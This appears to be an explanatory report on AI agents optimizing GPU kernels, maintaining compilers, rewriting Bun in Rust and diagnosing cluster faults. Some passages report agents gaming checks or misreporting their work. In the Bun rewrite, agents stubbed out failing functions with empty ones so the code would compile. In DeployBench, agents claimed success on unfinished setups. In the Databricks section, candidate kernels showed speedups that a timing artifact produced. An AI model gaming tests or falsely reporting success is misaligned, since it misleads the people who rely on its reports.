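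The model's small size is another limitation. GPT-2's smallest version has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the table of numbers representing them contains 31% of the model's weights. In a 100-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 130,000 and 12,000 numbers per token, the table would contain less than 2%. A faster kernel for the final error calculation, like the one in record 60, would probably save a much smaller share of the larger model's time. Other improvements become more valuable with scale, so the contest may understate their gains.

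### Putting a new kernel into a serving engine

In serving, the most direct way to measure what a new kernel saves is to run the complete engine on the same requests with the old kernel and then with the new one. The difference in tokens per second includes any effect on the rest of the engine, which timing the kernel alone leaves out. FlashInfer-Bench makes this comparison easier because it can redirect a running engine's calls to the fastest validated kernel.

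Shen and colleagues name FlashInfer-Bench and AgentCompile as projects that evaluate generated kernels inside serving engines. They also find that most methods in their survey operate within a single stage of the infrastructure. Most AI-written kernels therefore have a reported speedup for the operation but no measurement of what a user or operator would gain.

#### Databricks' specialized kernels

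In September 2026, Databricks reported that its system Proteus had generated kernels 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones available in vLLM. They perform parts of the model Qwen 3.5 122B on B200 GPUs. The figures are the company's own and cover individual kernels, with no result for the complete model. The possible range is wide, depending on the share of the running time these kernels originally took:

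| Original share of running time | Whole model, if kernels are 1.8x as fast | Whole model, if kernels are 5.2x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02x | 1.04x |
| 20% | 1.10x | 1.19x |
| 50% | 1.29x | 1.68x |

Databricks describes only one kernel in detail, and it improved by less than 1.8x. The kernel handles the decode step of Gated Delta Networks (GDN), and the existing version took 0.025 milliseconds. Proteus first produced a correct but slower kernel, then ran separate searches for different input sizes. It reached speedups of 1.5x for a single request and 1.6x for a batch of four. The fastest kernel took 0.018 milliseconds, a saving of 0.007 milliseconds per call. A model that makes 36 such calls in a 10-millisecond pass would save about 0.25 milliseconds, or 2.5%.

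The 1.6x kernel is safe only for batches of four, the size it was written for, but a serving engine's batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. If batches of four account for a tenth of the operation's time, this kernel cuts the total by less than 4%. Databricks intends to combine the specialized pieces into a production kernel, so the full benefit requires many pieces, each validated separately.

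Databricks also found ways a candidate could look faster without saving anything in use. In one case, involving rotary position embeddings (which encode each token's position in the text), a candidate could record a batch of GPU launches and replay them as one unit, while the baseline launched each piece separately. A serving engine that already replays its launches would gain nothing from this. Databricks now times both the same way, sometimes with several timers, and automatically flags speedups that exceed the hardware's limits.

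In Databricks' design, the agent can write a kernel in any way, but a strict outer system checks it and controls which kernels can ship. The company does not mention a step where engineers approve kernels. It calls reliable, production-ready systems of this kind "a challenging frontier", so its speedups are not evidence that customers already receive savings.

#### Together AI's compiler

Together AI, the cloud provider whose agents did better with source code than with an intermediate representation, reports results for complete models. *Together Compiler* (November 4, 2026) reports a throughput gain of up to 3.7x and says the system can optimize an open model in under 24 hours. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) says the 3.7x figure is for tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X. The figure comes from the company's own benchmarks, and there is no published independent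 test.

A throughput gain of 3.7x means that each token takes 73% less GPU time. Improving a kernel that accounts for 5% of that time could save at most 5%. Either the agents sped up the code that takes most of the running time, or the original setup used the chip badly. Both are plausible, since libraries for AMD chips are uneven and Together AI's agents can change many kernels at once. The company's headline figure is "up to" 3.7x, so other models or workloads gained less, and the headline does not give a typical result.

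Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* compares the agents' code with a stronger baseline, megakernels that experts wrote by hand to combine much of a model's work in a single kernel. On a B200, Llama 3.2 1B produced 2,118 tokens per second with the agents' code and 1,649 with the megakernels, a gain of 28%. An operator would need 78 GPUs instead of 100 to serve the same traffic.

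The model could probably run somewhat faster still. If this test handled one request at a time with 16-bit weights, the chip had to read about 2.5 GB for each token. At the B200's memory bandwidth of roughly 8 trillion bytes a second, this takes 0.31 milliseconds, so any further speedup would be about 1.5x at most. Removing gaps between kernels also helps more in a model this small than in a larger one, because each kernel finishes quickly and the gaps make up more of the total time.

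Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference* presents the compiler as a way to keep serving systems tuned as models, traffic and chips change. Cross reports that engineers must approve every change before it goes into production, even if it did well in tests, because a mistake in a kernel can cause an outage. Together AI has not published how this review works, so it is unclear whether engineers examine each kernel closely or mainly confirm that it passed its tests. At launch, access for customers with dedicated deployments was still in beta.

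### Whether the gains compound

Novikov and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve has improved the training of the Gemini models it runs on. Each improvement might therefore help produce the next, and small savings could eventually add up to a large speedup.

The total depends on whether later gains are as large as the first. In the following two illustrations, the first round makes training 1% faster. The gain then either stays at 1% or halves in each round:

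| Rounds | Every gain is 1% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01x | 1.01x |
| 5 | 1.05x | 1.02x |
| 10 | 1.10x | 1.02x |
| 50 | 1.64x | 1.02x |

More generally, if the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the one before, small gains add up to approximately

total gain = g / (1 − r), for r below 1

If the first gain is 1% and each later gain is r times the one before it, the total approaches 2% when r is 0.5 and about 10% when r is 0.9. When r is 1, the total keeps growing without limit.

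Amdahl's law puts r below 1 for repeated improvements to the same kernel. If AlphaEvolve could repeatedly make its Gemini kernel 1.23 times as fast, the successive savings would be 1.0%, 0.81% and 0.66% of the original training time. Each saving is 0.81 times the last because the kernel takes less time after each speedup, and their total can never exceed 5.3%.

Fifty gains of 1% would therefore have to come from many parts of the system. Together they would cut training time by 39%, as much as seven kernels of this size take up. Well-tuned kernels can't provide all of that saving because they already run fairly close to their rooflines. The rest would have to come from badly tuned code, idle chips, or changes to the model and training method.

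The NanoGPT speedrun shows that gains can keep multiplying when contestants can change all of these things. Its 77 records together produced a 31x speedup, compared with 1.64x in the illustration. But the largest contribution came from ideas imported from research outside the contest. Faster training shortened each experiment and may have helped people find the next improvement, although we can't tell from the record history how much it helped.

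Savings can lead to further savings in two ways. First, the freed computing time can be used for more search. This effect is probably weak, because 1% more computing allows about 1% more attempts, and in CompoundingKernel's search the last 98% of candidates produced only 19% of the gain in score. Second, the freed time can be used to train better models. GPT-6 Astra found designs that earlier models missed, so a new model can revive a search that had stopped making progress. But a 1% saving in training time allows only a slightly better model, and most of the improvement between model generations has other causes.

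Gains also disappear over time, because a new chip can make a kernel's tuning useless and a new model may not use the operation at all. If a company gained 1% every month but lost each gain after two years, its advantage would level off at about 1.27x. Some improvements can instead become part of new hardware. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU, although Novikov and colleagues do not say how much speed or power it saves.

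#### Measurements that would settle it

Measuring how much each round of search speeds up a complete training run would show whether the gains are shrinking, provided the company used the same workload and spent the same amount on each round. Steady gains of 1% would total 5.1% after five rounds, while gains that started at 1% and halved each round would total just under 2%. The company would need to measure training times to within a few tenths of a percent, which is feasible if it averages over thousands of steps. Google's figures for the Gemini kernel cover a single round, so they are compatible with either pattern.

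Even a steady series would not prove that earlier gains lead to later ones, because engineers and new research also contribute to it. Two further experiments could separate the causes. The first would measure the effect of a better model by having an old and a new model search from the same starting code with the same budget. The second would have the same model search with the old infrastructure and then with the improved one, again for the same money. Any additional gain with the improved infrastructure would be the direct feedback from faster components.

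### The cost of the search

A saving also has to repay the computing time used to find it. Counting only GPU time,

hours of use to break even = GPU-hours of search / (GPUs in use × share of time saved)

A search for a faster kernel that occupies 30 GPUs for a day uses 720 GPU-hours. If the new kernel saves 1% of GPU time, a company running 100 GPUs continuously breaks even after 30 days, while one running 10,000 breaks even in about seven hours. If traffic changes after two weeks and the kernel is no longer suitable, the smaller company never recovers the GPU-hours it used.

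Language-model tokens also cost money. In one long run of Proteus, the model used most of its tokens to look up and sort notes from earlier attempts, and these notes did not make the next kernel better. Databricks reduced the cost by giving the model a few specific lessons and reorganizing its notes in background jobs.

The compute used for validation is harder to reduce. Databricks writes that it can produce many drafts in parallel but has to test them on real GPUs, in isolation and more than once. The total should also include searches that find nothing. If the 100-GPU company above ran ten searches at 720 GPU-hours each and got one useful kernel, it would have used 7,200 GPU-hours and would need 300 days to break even.

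The time engineers spend on review also limits the speedup. If tuning a model used to take 15 working days, including two for review, and agents cut the other 13 to one, the job would take three days, a 5x speedup. Even if the agents' work took no time, review would still take two days, so the speedup could not exceed 7.5x.

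## Maintaining low-level code over time

After a project reviews and accepts a new kernel or compiler pass, somebody has to keep it working as chips, models and other libraries change. Automated search can't easily do this work, because upkeep has no single score like running time. A maintainer deciding whether to accept a kernel that is 5% faster also has to consider how readable it is, how many kinds of chip it runs on and who will fix it next year.

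The consequences of a change can take months to appear. For eight months, a workaround hid the bug that caused Anthropic's 2025 fault. Users also come to depend on old behavior, even when nobody promised it, as some did with Triton's automatic fused multiply-adds.

Often only a few people know why the code was written as it was, and one person may be in charge of a whole component, as with Triton's AMD backend in 2024. Writing this knowledge down helps agents too. In *D2K-BENCH*, Li and colleagues found that a description of the expert's design raised the share of correct kernels from 93.1% to 98.5% and made the kernels faster. Nobody has a similar collection of notes explaining why odd-looking lines in old kernels have to stay.

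### From a new chip to a release

Suppose a chip maker brings out a new accelerator, and a user asks for support in vLLM by opening an issue on the project's public tracker. The work might go like this:

1. The maintainers find out what is missing. vLLM relies on PyTorch, Triton and kernel libraries, so much of the work belongs to other projects with their own reviewers and release dates.
2. Triton's developers teach the compiler the chip's new instructions. If the chip drops old ones, as Blackwell did, the kernels that use them need replacing.
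3. PyTorch's developers produce a version for the chip, and the libraries that depend on PyTorch have to work with it.
4. vLLM's developers pick a kernel for each operation on the new chip, with a slower general kernel as a fallback.
5. Somebody supplies machines with the chip for the automatic tests, and reviewers check that nothing has become slower or stopped working on the older chips.
6. The project publishes a release, and users report problems with combinations that nobody tried.

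Agents can already do much of the coding in steps 2 and 4. The number of combinations of model, chip and number format is harder to deal with. Twenty models, six chips and three number formats make 360 combinations, and a seventh chip adds 60. vLLM's nightly runs cover 17 combinations of model and chip.

A kernel can also give correct answers on a new chip but run far too slowly, a problem that a test of the answers alone would miss. Red Hat ran the same operations on four GPUs from different vendors. For a matrix multiplication fused with an activation function, Helion was among the fastest methods on one data center GPU, but on one consumer GPU it reached only 27 trillion operations a second, while the other methods exceeded 150 trillion.

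Red Hat's engineers also had to repair the kernels written by KernelLLM, a model trained to write Triton. The kernels were written for particular input sizes, mixed up number formats and divided the work incorrectly. In one of them, the engineers raised the precision of intermediate results by hand.

### Tests on real repositories

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this kind of work. The researchers examined about 2,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang and chose 31 that the projects had accepted. Thirteen speed up an existing Triton kernel, seven fix or extend one, and eleven add a new one. A model has to write its own version of each kernel from a description, with access to the repository, and the researchers then run the complete framework with the model's kernel.

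A solution has to do as well as the accepted version on the project's own unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. It must not lower the accuracy of the AI model that uses it. It also has to satisfy

S_first ≥ 0.98 and S_later ≥ 0.98

where each S is the delay with the accepted kernel divided by the delay with the new one, for the first token and for each later token. The new kernel can therefore make the framework at most about 2% slower than the experts' version does.

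| Model | Passed all unit tests | Kept the model's accuracy, among those that passed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45% | 58% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 50% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 42% | 40% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 44% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 45% | 45% | 13% |

About half of the kernels that passed every unit test reduced the accuracy of a model that used them, and a maintainer who relied on those tests would have merged them. The models writing the kernels solved 23% of the tasks that asked for a faster version of an existing kernel, but only 5% of those that asked for a new one. Younesian and colleagues also found that agents writing kernels for AMD chips did better when they had an existing kernel to build on.

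Huang and colleagues traced 65% of the unit-test failures to basic mistakes in Triton. For example, one model needed the smaller of two numbers but used `tl.min`, which finds the smallest entry in a tensor, instead of `tl.minimum`. Another 29% came from misunderstanding the kernel's job in the repository. One kernel wrote values for an invalid segment of data when it should have stopped, which corrupted a later step that combined the segments.

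Newer models probably make far fewer mistakes of the first kind, since GPT-6 Astra now writes correct code even in PTX. The models in this test date from December 2025 to March 2026, and they worked through a simple agent with only a command line. The test ran on RTX 3090 cards, consumer GPUs from 2020, so the speed results are weak evidence about current data center chips.

The benchmark also leaves out much of a maintainer's job. Huang and colleagues kept only changes that had tests and a clear goal, and they told the model which function to write. The model did not have to decide what to change, persuade a reviewer or deal with complaints after the release.

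GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks from 2025, test optimization in larger projects such as NumPy and pandas. Both take speed improvements that experts made in a project's history and compare an agent's version with the expert's. In the first results, agents matched the expert on fewer than 5% of GSO's tasks, and on SWE-fficiency they averaged less than 0.15 times the expert's speedup. Later models have solved several times as many GSO tasks. The agent has to find the slow code itself, which most kernel benchmarks don't require, but each task has an improvement to find because somebody has already made one.

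*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) resembles ordinary maintenance less. Its 12 self-contained C programs contain planted slowdowns, and a bug report describes each one. Removing these slowdowns has no hidden drawbacks, whereas slow code in an old library may be slow for a good reason.

#### How much the results vary

The same agent can produce very different speedups on the same task. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) measures this variation and calculates the smallest difference between two agents that a comparison on n kernels can reliably detect:

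ratio = e^(2.8 × √2 × σ / √n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup across repeated runs. For a model called OSS-120B, σ is 0.41, so a test on 40 kernels can detect a 1.3x difference in speed. For Qwen3.8-27B, σ is 1.09, and the same test can only detect a difference of at least 2.0x. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 290 kernels with OSS-120B and 2,000 with Qwen3.8-27B.

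*Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests the optimization of whole applications with 32 tasks. In its first version, eight agents ran three times per task and four, including GPT-6 Astra, ran once. Its developers concluded that a single run could not rank agents a few points apart, so they left the first version's scores out of their main comparison. In *RealisticTritonBench*, Qwen3.5 led GPT-5.4 by three tasks out of 31, which is too small a lead to show which model maintains code better.

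### Finding silent errors in PyTorch's compiler

Finding bugs suits AI better than most maintenance, because a person can check a reported bug without trusting the model that found it. This is especially useful for errors that give no warning. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, and in 57 of those the compiled model gave wrong answers without warning. One such bug kept OLMo, an open language model, from training properly.

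The researchers first studied 116 old bugs of this kind and sorted them by cause. They then tried five existing testing tools on 77 of them, and the tools together found 26. The tools covered most of the relevant operations but rarely combined them in the way that triggered the bug.

AlignGuard, the researchers' own system, uses language models to create those combinations. GPT-4o reads an old bug report and its fix, describes what triggered the error, and turns the description into rules for changing a test, such as "if the program makes a second view of the same data, modify that view." A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, applies the rules to 341 tests from PyTorch's collection. Each new test runs the program with and without torch.compile and compares the results.

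One of the bugs it found involves a small table x whose first row is 0, 2. The program copies x into a larger table, swaps the first two columns of the copy and adds x to them. The swapped row is 2, 0, so the correct sum is 2, 2. The compiled program returned 4, 0, as if the swap had changed x as well. The program didn't crash, so a user would have had to calculate the answer separately to notice the error.

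AlignGuard found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority, which is a very good result for models that were already old. But people did a lot of the work. The researchers sorted the old bugs and removed false alarms and duplicates before reporting anything. They don't say how many false alarms they removed, so the labor per bug is unknown. By the time of the paper, PyTorch's developers had fixed ten of the 23, including only one of the seven that involved individual operations or combinations of them.

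### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Many people depend on Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it kept leaking memory and crashing. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

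Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Such estimates are usually too low, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* While some engineers rewrite a program, others keep adding features to the old version that the new one must then match, so a nine-month plan can take two years. An 11-day translation largely avoids this problem.

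#### What the tests and the engineer contributed

Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. The old code also served as a precise description of what the agents' new code should do. Sumner asked for a close translation with the same structure, leaving improvements for later. This kept design decisions to a minimum and let engineers who knew the old code find their way around the new one.

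Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the results up as a guide for the other agents. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and two others checked it for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning.

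The process still went wrong several times. Within two minutes of the start of the full run, agents were undoing one another's work with commands that affected the whole repository, so Sumner forbade those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced the functions that failed with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Sumner normally corrected the instructions rather than the code, which is practical when agents write 1,300 lines a minute.

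The final change added just over a million lines, too many for anyone to review in the usual way. Reading all of it during those 11 days would have meant getting through about 2.5 lines a second for ten hours a day. Sumner read parts of it alongside the Zig version and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. The project merged the code when every test passed on all six platforms. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

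#### How the code held up

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions caused by the translation, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one check that a result was correct also added a file to a list. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every version of the program, but Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive. The file was therefore missing from the list, and a feature that reloads edited code broke for some users.

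In another case, an agent set a block size to 64, where the Zig code used up to 2,048. A comment marked the value as temporary, but nobody replaced it. The smaller size lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more. The tests missed the problem because none was large enough to reach the limit.

The new version of Bun also fixed old problems. After 2,000 builds in one process, it used 609 MB of memory, down from 6,745 MB. It ran 2% to 5% faster. Claude Code began using the Rust version in June, before its public release. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this by finding Bun's unreleased version number in an installed copy of Claude Code.

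Outside Anthropic, the database company Prisma put the Rust version into production and found it behaved better than the stable release had in the company's own tests. Its engineers also found the new code easier to contribute to. They warn that people still need to review the translated code and audit the "unsafe" sections, in which Rust's compiler does not check memory use. These sections made up about 4% of the code in July, and most were single lines that call C or C++ libraries.

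The first public Rust release, Bun 1.4, also added many features, which makes its later problems hard to trace to the translation. Bun 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, and its release notes describe at least 14 as regressions from 1.4.0. One made Bun abandon some network requests too early, and another stopped it from finding certain addresses on company networks. Bun 1.4.2 then fixed two more regressions, at least one of them introduced in 1.4.1. These regressions look normal for a large project that changes quickly, and the translation has not made Bun unmaintainable. A few months of releases can't show whether the code will be easy to change in several years.

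Bun is also a favorable case because its developers had a working program to copy, tests that didn't depend on the language, and an engineer who had written much of the original. A team adding support for a new chip to a compiler has no earlier version for that chip to copy. Carlini's agents, which wrote a C compiler from scratch, had more trouble with later changes.

#### Correct parts in a slow whole

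VibeTensor, a framework resembling PyTorch that NVIDIA researchers released in January 2026, is a useful contrast because agents had to design its parts as well as write them. People gave general directions but did not review each change by hand. Agents wrote the code and ran the builds and tests, including comparisons with PyTorch. The framework could train small models, but more slowly than PyTorch.

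The researchers describe a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that are correct separately work badly together. One cause was a simple lock that protected the calculation of gradients (the values used to adjust a model during training). The lock was safe, but it made calculations wait for one another and left fast kernels idle. The tests could not reveal this because each part passed its own test. In Bun, the agents inherited a structure that already performed well, so they had fewer chances to make this kind of mistake.

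### What open-source projects require

Agents can produce changes much faster than maintainers can read them. vLLM accepts about 64 changes a day. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 32 hours a day, which is full-time work for four people. Twice as many submissions would require eight people, and rejected changes also take time to review.

LLVM adopted a policy in early 2026 requiring a "human in the loop." Contributors can use any tool, but they must read and understand everything an AI system writes before asking anyone else to review it, and they must answer reviewers' questions themselves. The policy bans agents that post in the project's spaces without a person's approval. Its general test is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it.

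LLVM also forbids using AI to fix issues it sets aside for newcomers. An agent could probably fix many of them in minutes, but the issues are meant to teach people how the project works. If agents fixed them all, fewer people would learn enough to become maintainers, and a project that depends on a few experts would become more fragile.

The contribution rules for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) make a person legally responsible for each change. Every change needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and an AI system may not add one. Contributors name the AI tools they used in a separate "Assisted-by" line. The vLLM project likewise rejects pull requests that come from an agent alone, and it requires the person submitting a change to check every line, run the relevant tests and be able to defend all of it.

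These rules would have prevented the Bun translation, since nobody read all of it. The Bun team could accept the risk of merging unread code because it controlled the project and would deal with the consequences itself. In a project like LLVM, an outside contributor can leave after the merge, and the maintainers then have to maintain code that nobody has fully understood.

AI contributions are much less of a burden when the evidence is quick to check. Each AlignGuard report contains a short program that gives a wrong answer. Bun's developers do something similar with fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something fails. The fuzzer runs all day and passes each failure to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for people to review. By July, 100 billion runs had led to only about 15 pull requests, few enough for the team to read carefully.

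## Diagnosing and repairing faults in running clusters

Even well-maintained software stops when the hardware it runs on fails, and in a large cluster this happens every day. While training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which gives this figure, also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. Someone has to find each fault and restart the job, and companies have started to give parts of this work to language models.

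### What goes wrong in a training run

The machines in a training run exchange results at every step, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,300 incidents from a year of AI work on Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that GPU failures caused 52% of them. About a third of the GPU failures were memory errors. In others, a GPU stopped executing or its machine could no longer detect it. Network links between GPUs in the same machine and between machines also fail.

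A machine that slows down is harder to find than one that stops, because it may not produce an error message. In a case from *ARGUS* (2026), a training job on about 4,000 GPUs went from 4 seconds per step to more than 200, and removing the affected machines restored normal speed. Lablup cites one study in which slow machines affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by 35% on average. In another study, most slowdowns came from unevenly divided work or pauses in the software, and replacing a machine would not fix those.

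Some faults corrupt results without stopping the job. GPU memory detects many such errors, but an undetected error can spread into the model's weights and every checkpoint saved afterwards. Operators then have to restore a checkpoint saved before the fault.

Users also cause faults. One type of Azure machine has eight network devices for training data and a ninth for control traffic. A user's settings included the ninth by mistake, and the job failed with an error message that it could not open the device. GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed a hardware fault because it lacked information about the ninth device's purpose.

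### From detection to a confirmed repair

Operators have to detect a fault, locate it, explain it, act on it and confirm that the action worked. In the ARGUS case, monitoring software detected the jump in step time, then compared how long different machines took for the same operations and marked the machines whose times stood out.

For many hardware faults, a simple lookup table can choose the action. NVIDIA's driver reports them as numbered codes, and Lablup lists the standard responses:

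| Code | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | The GPU has dropped off its machine's internal connection | Reboot the machine |
| 119 | The GPU's control processor did not answer in time | Reset the GPU |
| 145, 149 | Error on a link between GPUs | Reset the GPU |
| 31 | A program used GPU memory incorrectly | Restart the program |
| 94 | Memory error that the GPU contained | Restart the program |

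Cloud providers already automate such responses without a language model. According to AWS's *Cluster repairs for GPU errors*, Amazon's service checks the GPUs after a failure, reboots or replaces the machine, and restarts the job, trying up to ten times.

The codes can be misleading, though. One Azure user got code 119, and a reboot cleared the error only until training resumed. The driver version in the user's software package did not match the one on the virtual machine, so the GPU was fine and no reset would fix the problem.

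Lablup's own system also retries failed jobs automatically. On a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, 4 of 12 series of retries succeeded (33.3%), compared with 12.5% for manual recovery. This is weak evidence for automation, because 12 series is a small sample and the two groups may have contained different faults.

#### Why diagnosis takes up the most time

A restarted job resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Frequent saving takes time away from training, while infrequent saving means repeating more work after a failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is

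interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes a minute and the job fails every 3.1 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take about 10% of the time. If saving takes five seconds, the best interval drops to less than 6 minutes and the lost time to 3%. Spending half an hour to find each fault would take another 16%, so once saving is fast, faster diagnosis can save much more time than even faster checkpoints. *SCOUT* (2026) makes the same point about systems that save frequent checkpoints in memory.

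### TSGuard's diagnoses on Azure

The median incident in Yang and colleagues' data took 52.5 hours to resolve. Users describe the same fault in very different ways and often leave out details, so engineers have to ask follow-up questions. TSGuard lets users run a diagnosis themselves before they contact Microsoft.

The system learns from past on-call records. It has a searchable database of old incidents, a set of rules about Azure's own systems, and a tree of possible causes with 6 main categories and 97 specific errors. A language model built most of the tree from the records, and experts attached diagnostic tests to it. For a new incident, TSGuard works through three methods:

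1. It finds the five most similar past incidents, picks up to two likely causes and runs the tests for them.
2. If the tests confirm neither, it works down the tree. At each level it picks up to three branches, tests the most likely one first and backs up if the evidence does not fit.
3. If the tree gives no answer, it suggests new causes based on the test results so far. If those fail too, it sends engineers a report of everything it tried.

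In one incident, a job failed because one machine refused a connection from another. The incident's description had too little information to match it to a past one. TSGuard went through the tree and found a dead link between GPUs.

Yang and colleagues built the database and tree from the older incidents in a set of 778 and tested the system on the latest 208. With GPT-4o, TSGuard found the right cause for about 86% of these. Its micro F1 score was 0.854, and its macro F1 score, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, was 0.816. The database search alone resolved 51%, and adding the tree raised this to 84%.

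The order of the tests mattered. When GPT-4o received the results of every test at once, its macro F1 score was only 0.427, because small fluctuations in the measurements obscured the important results. Running all the tests also took 830 seconds, compared with 304 for TSGuard.

TSGuard is much weaker on unfamiliar faults. When the researchers removed individual causes from the tree, its accuracy on the removed cause fell only from 100% to 93.8% for illegal memory access, but from 42.5% to zero for a version mismatch between a host and its virtual machine. The test set was also easier than real work in one respect, because it excluded incidents whose cause nobody had established. The 28 incidents that TSGuard failed to resolve in one run had taken engineers a median of 123 hours.

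A newer model than GPT-4o would probably form better hypotheses, but it would still need the records, because facts such as the purpose of the ninth network device are internal to Microsoft.

### SchedMate and the first error in a log

One fault can set off thousands of later error messages, so the first one is often the most informative. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how SchedMate finds the first error message by binary search. The system checks a passage in the middle of the log. If it contains errors, the system searches the earlier half, and otherwise the later half. A log with a million passages needs about 20 checks.

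A language model is then given the lines around the first error and classifies the fault as one in the infrastructure, the framework or the user's code. For an infrastructure fault, it also identifies the part that probably failed. SchedMate uses the job's source code only for scheduling, not for diagnosis.

On 300 failed jobs, a small model with 7 billion parameters identified infrastructure failures with an F1 score of 67.7%, where

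F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Its precision was 75.7%, so about a quarter of its alarms were false. Its recall, calculated from the formula, was 61%, so it missed about four in ten infrastructure failures. Without the binary search, its F1 score was only 11.1%. A model with 32 billion parameters did equally well without the search.

Besides diagnosing faults, SchedMate can test the suspected part, take the machine out of service, bring in a replacement and restart the job from its last checkpoint. This cut average completion time by about 12.5% in a simulator, but the team's test on 128 real GPUs covered scheduling, not repairs.

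An older system, described in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), uses GPT-4 to examine only failures that no existing rule matches. Once somebody has resolved a new failure, the GPT-4 agent writes a rule that recognizes it, so the same failure doesn't need GPT-4 again. For infrastructure faults, automatic tests then locate the bad machines. The researchers report that the rules, GPT-4 and the tests together reduced manual intervention by about 90%.

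### Agents that carry out repairs

Shen and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that researchers had tested fault diagnosis on production incidents from AI clusters, but had not tested repairing those faults. They also found no language-model agents that deal with slow machines or decide when and where to save checkpoints.

Companies may be further along in automating repairs than the published research. TSGuard only diagnoses faults, because its developers considered unsupervised repairs by a language model too risky. But Iruretagoyena (2026), an engineer at Microsoft AI, writes in the abstract of a conference talk that AI agents "now handle routine failures" in the company's GPU fleet. The agents choose from a fixed list of actions, base their decisions on evidence, gain independence in stages and pass difficult cases to people. The abstract gives no success rates, so it is unclear how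 well the agents perform.

Other recent work on AI clusters still centers on diagnosis or uses fixed rules for repair. *Diagnose Distributed AI Workload Failures with NVIDIA Attribution* (NVIDIA, 2026) presents an open-source tool that combines logs, measurements and the scheduler's records into a diagnosis. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that run experiments on recommendation systems in production. When a training job fails, ordinary code classifies the failure, abandons the job if the error would recur, and otherwise retries it once without human involvement. The code considers infrastructure symptoms last, because a bug may abort a job in a way that looks like a temporary fault.

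*SREGym* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can diagnose and then fix live faults in ordinary cloud systems. It reports that three agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did both on 58% to 64% of familiar kinds of problems, but on only 15% to 28% of new ones. The new problems include hardware faults and failures with two interacting causes. In the failures with two causes, the agents usually found the visible trigger but missed the interaction.

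*LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications* (2026) qualifies the finding on checkpoints. Agents added checkpoints to 16 scientific programs, choosing what to save and where in the code to save it, and produced working code in 41 of 48 combinations of program and model. However, these programs did not train AI models, and writing checkpoint code is a different task from deciding how often a live job should save.

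The finding still appears to hold for slow machines. Amazon's *Guard* (2026) monitors training, tests suspect machines separately and deals with the slow ones, apparently without a language model. The ARGUS team is still working on connecting agents to its measurements. A language model may add little here, since a statistical comparison can locate a slow machine and a formula can set the checkpoint interval. A language model is more useful when the cause of a problem is unclear.

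### Knowing when a repair is finished

Operators usually set up a replacement machine from a prepared software image. When no image works, somebody has to install compatible drivers, libraries and programs. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this work with 51 tasks from 49 published research projects. For each task, the agent received a paper, its code and a fresh virtual machine. A hidden test then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments.

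GPT-5.3-Codex completed 51.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.4-Mini 7.8%, with three other models in between. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own before running out of time or steps, and in 60 of those it reported success. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex set up a method for adapting language models and tested it on a toy model. The test worked, but the paper's experiment needed another package that the agent had not installed.

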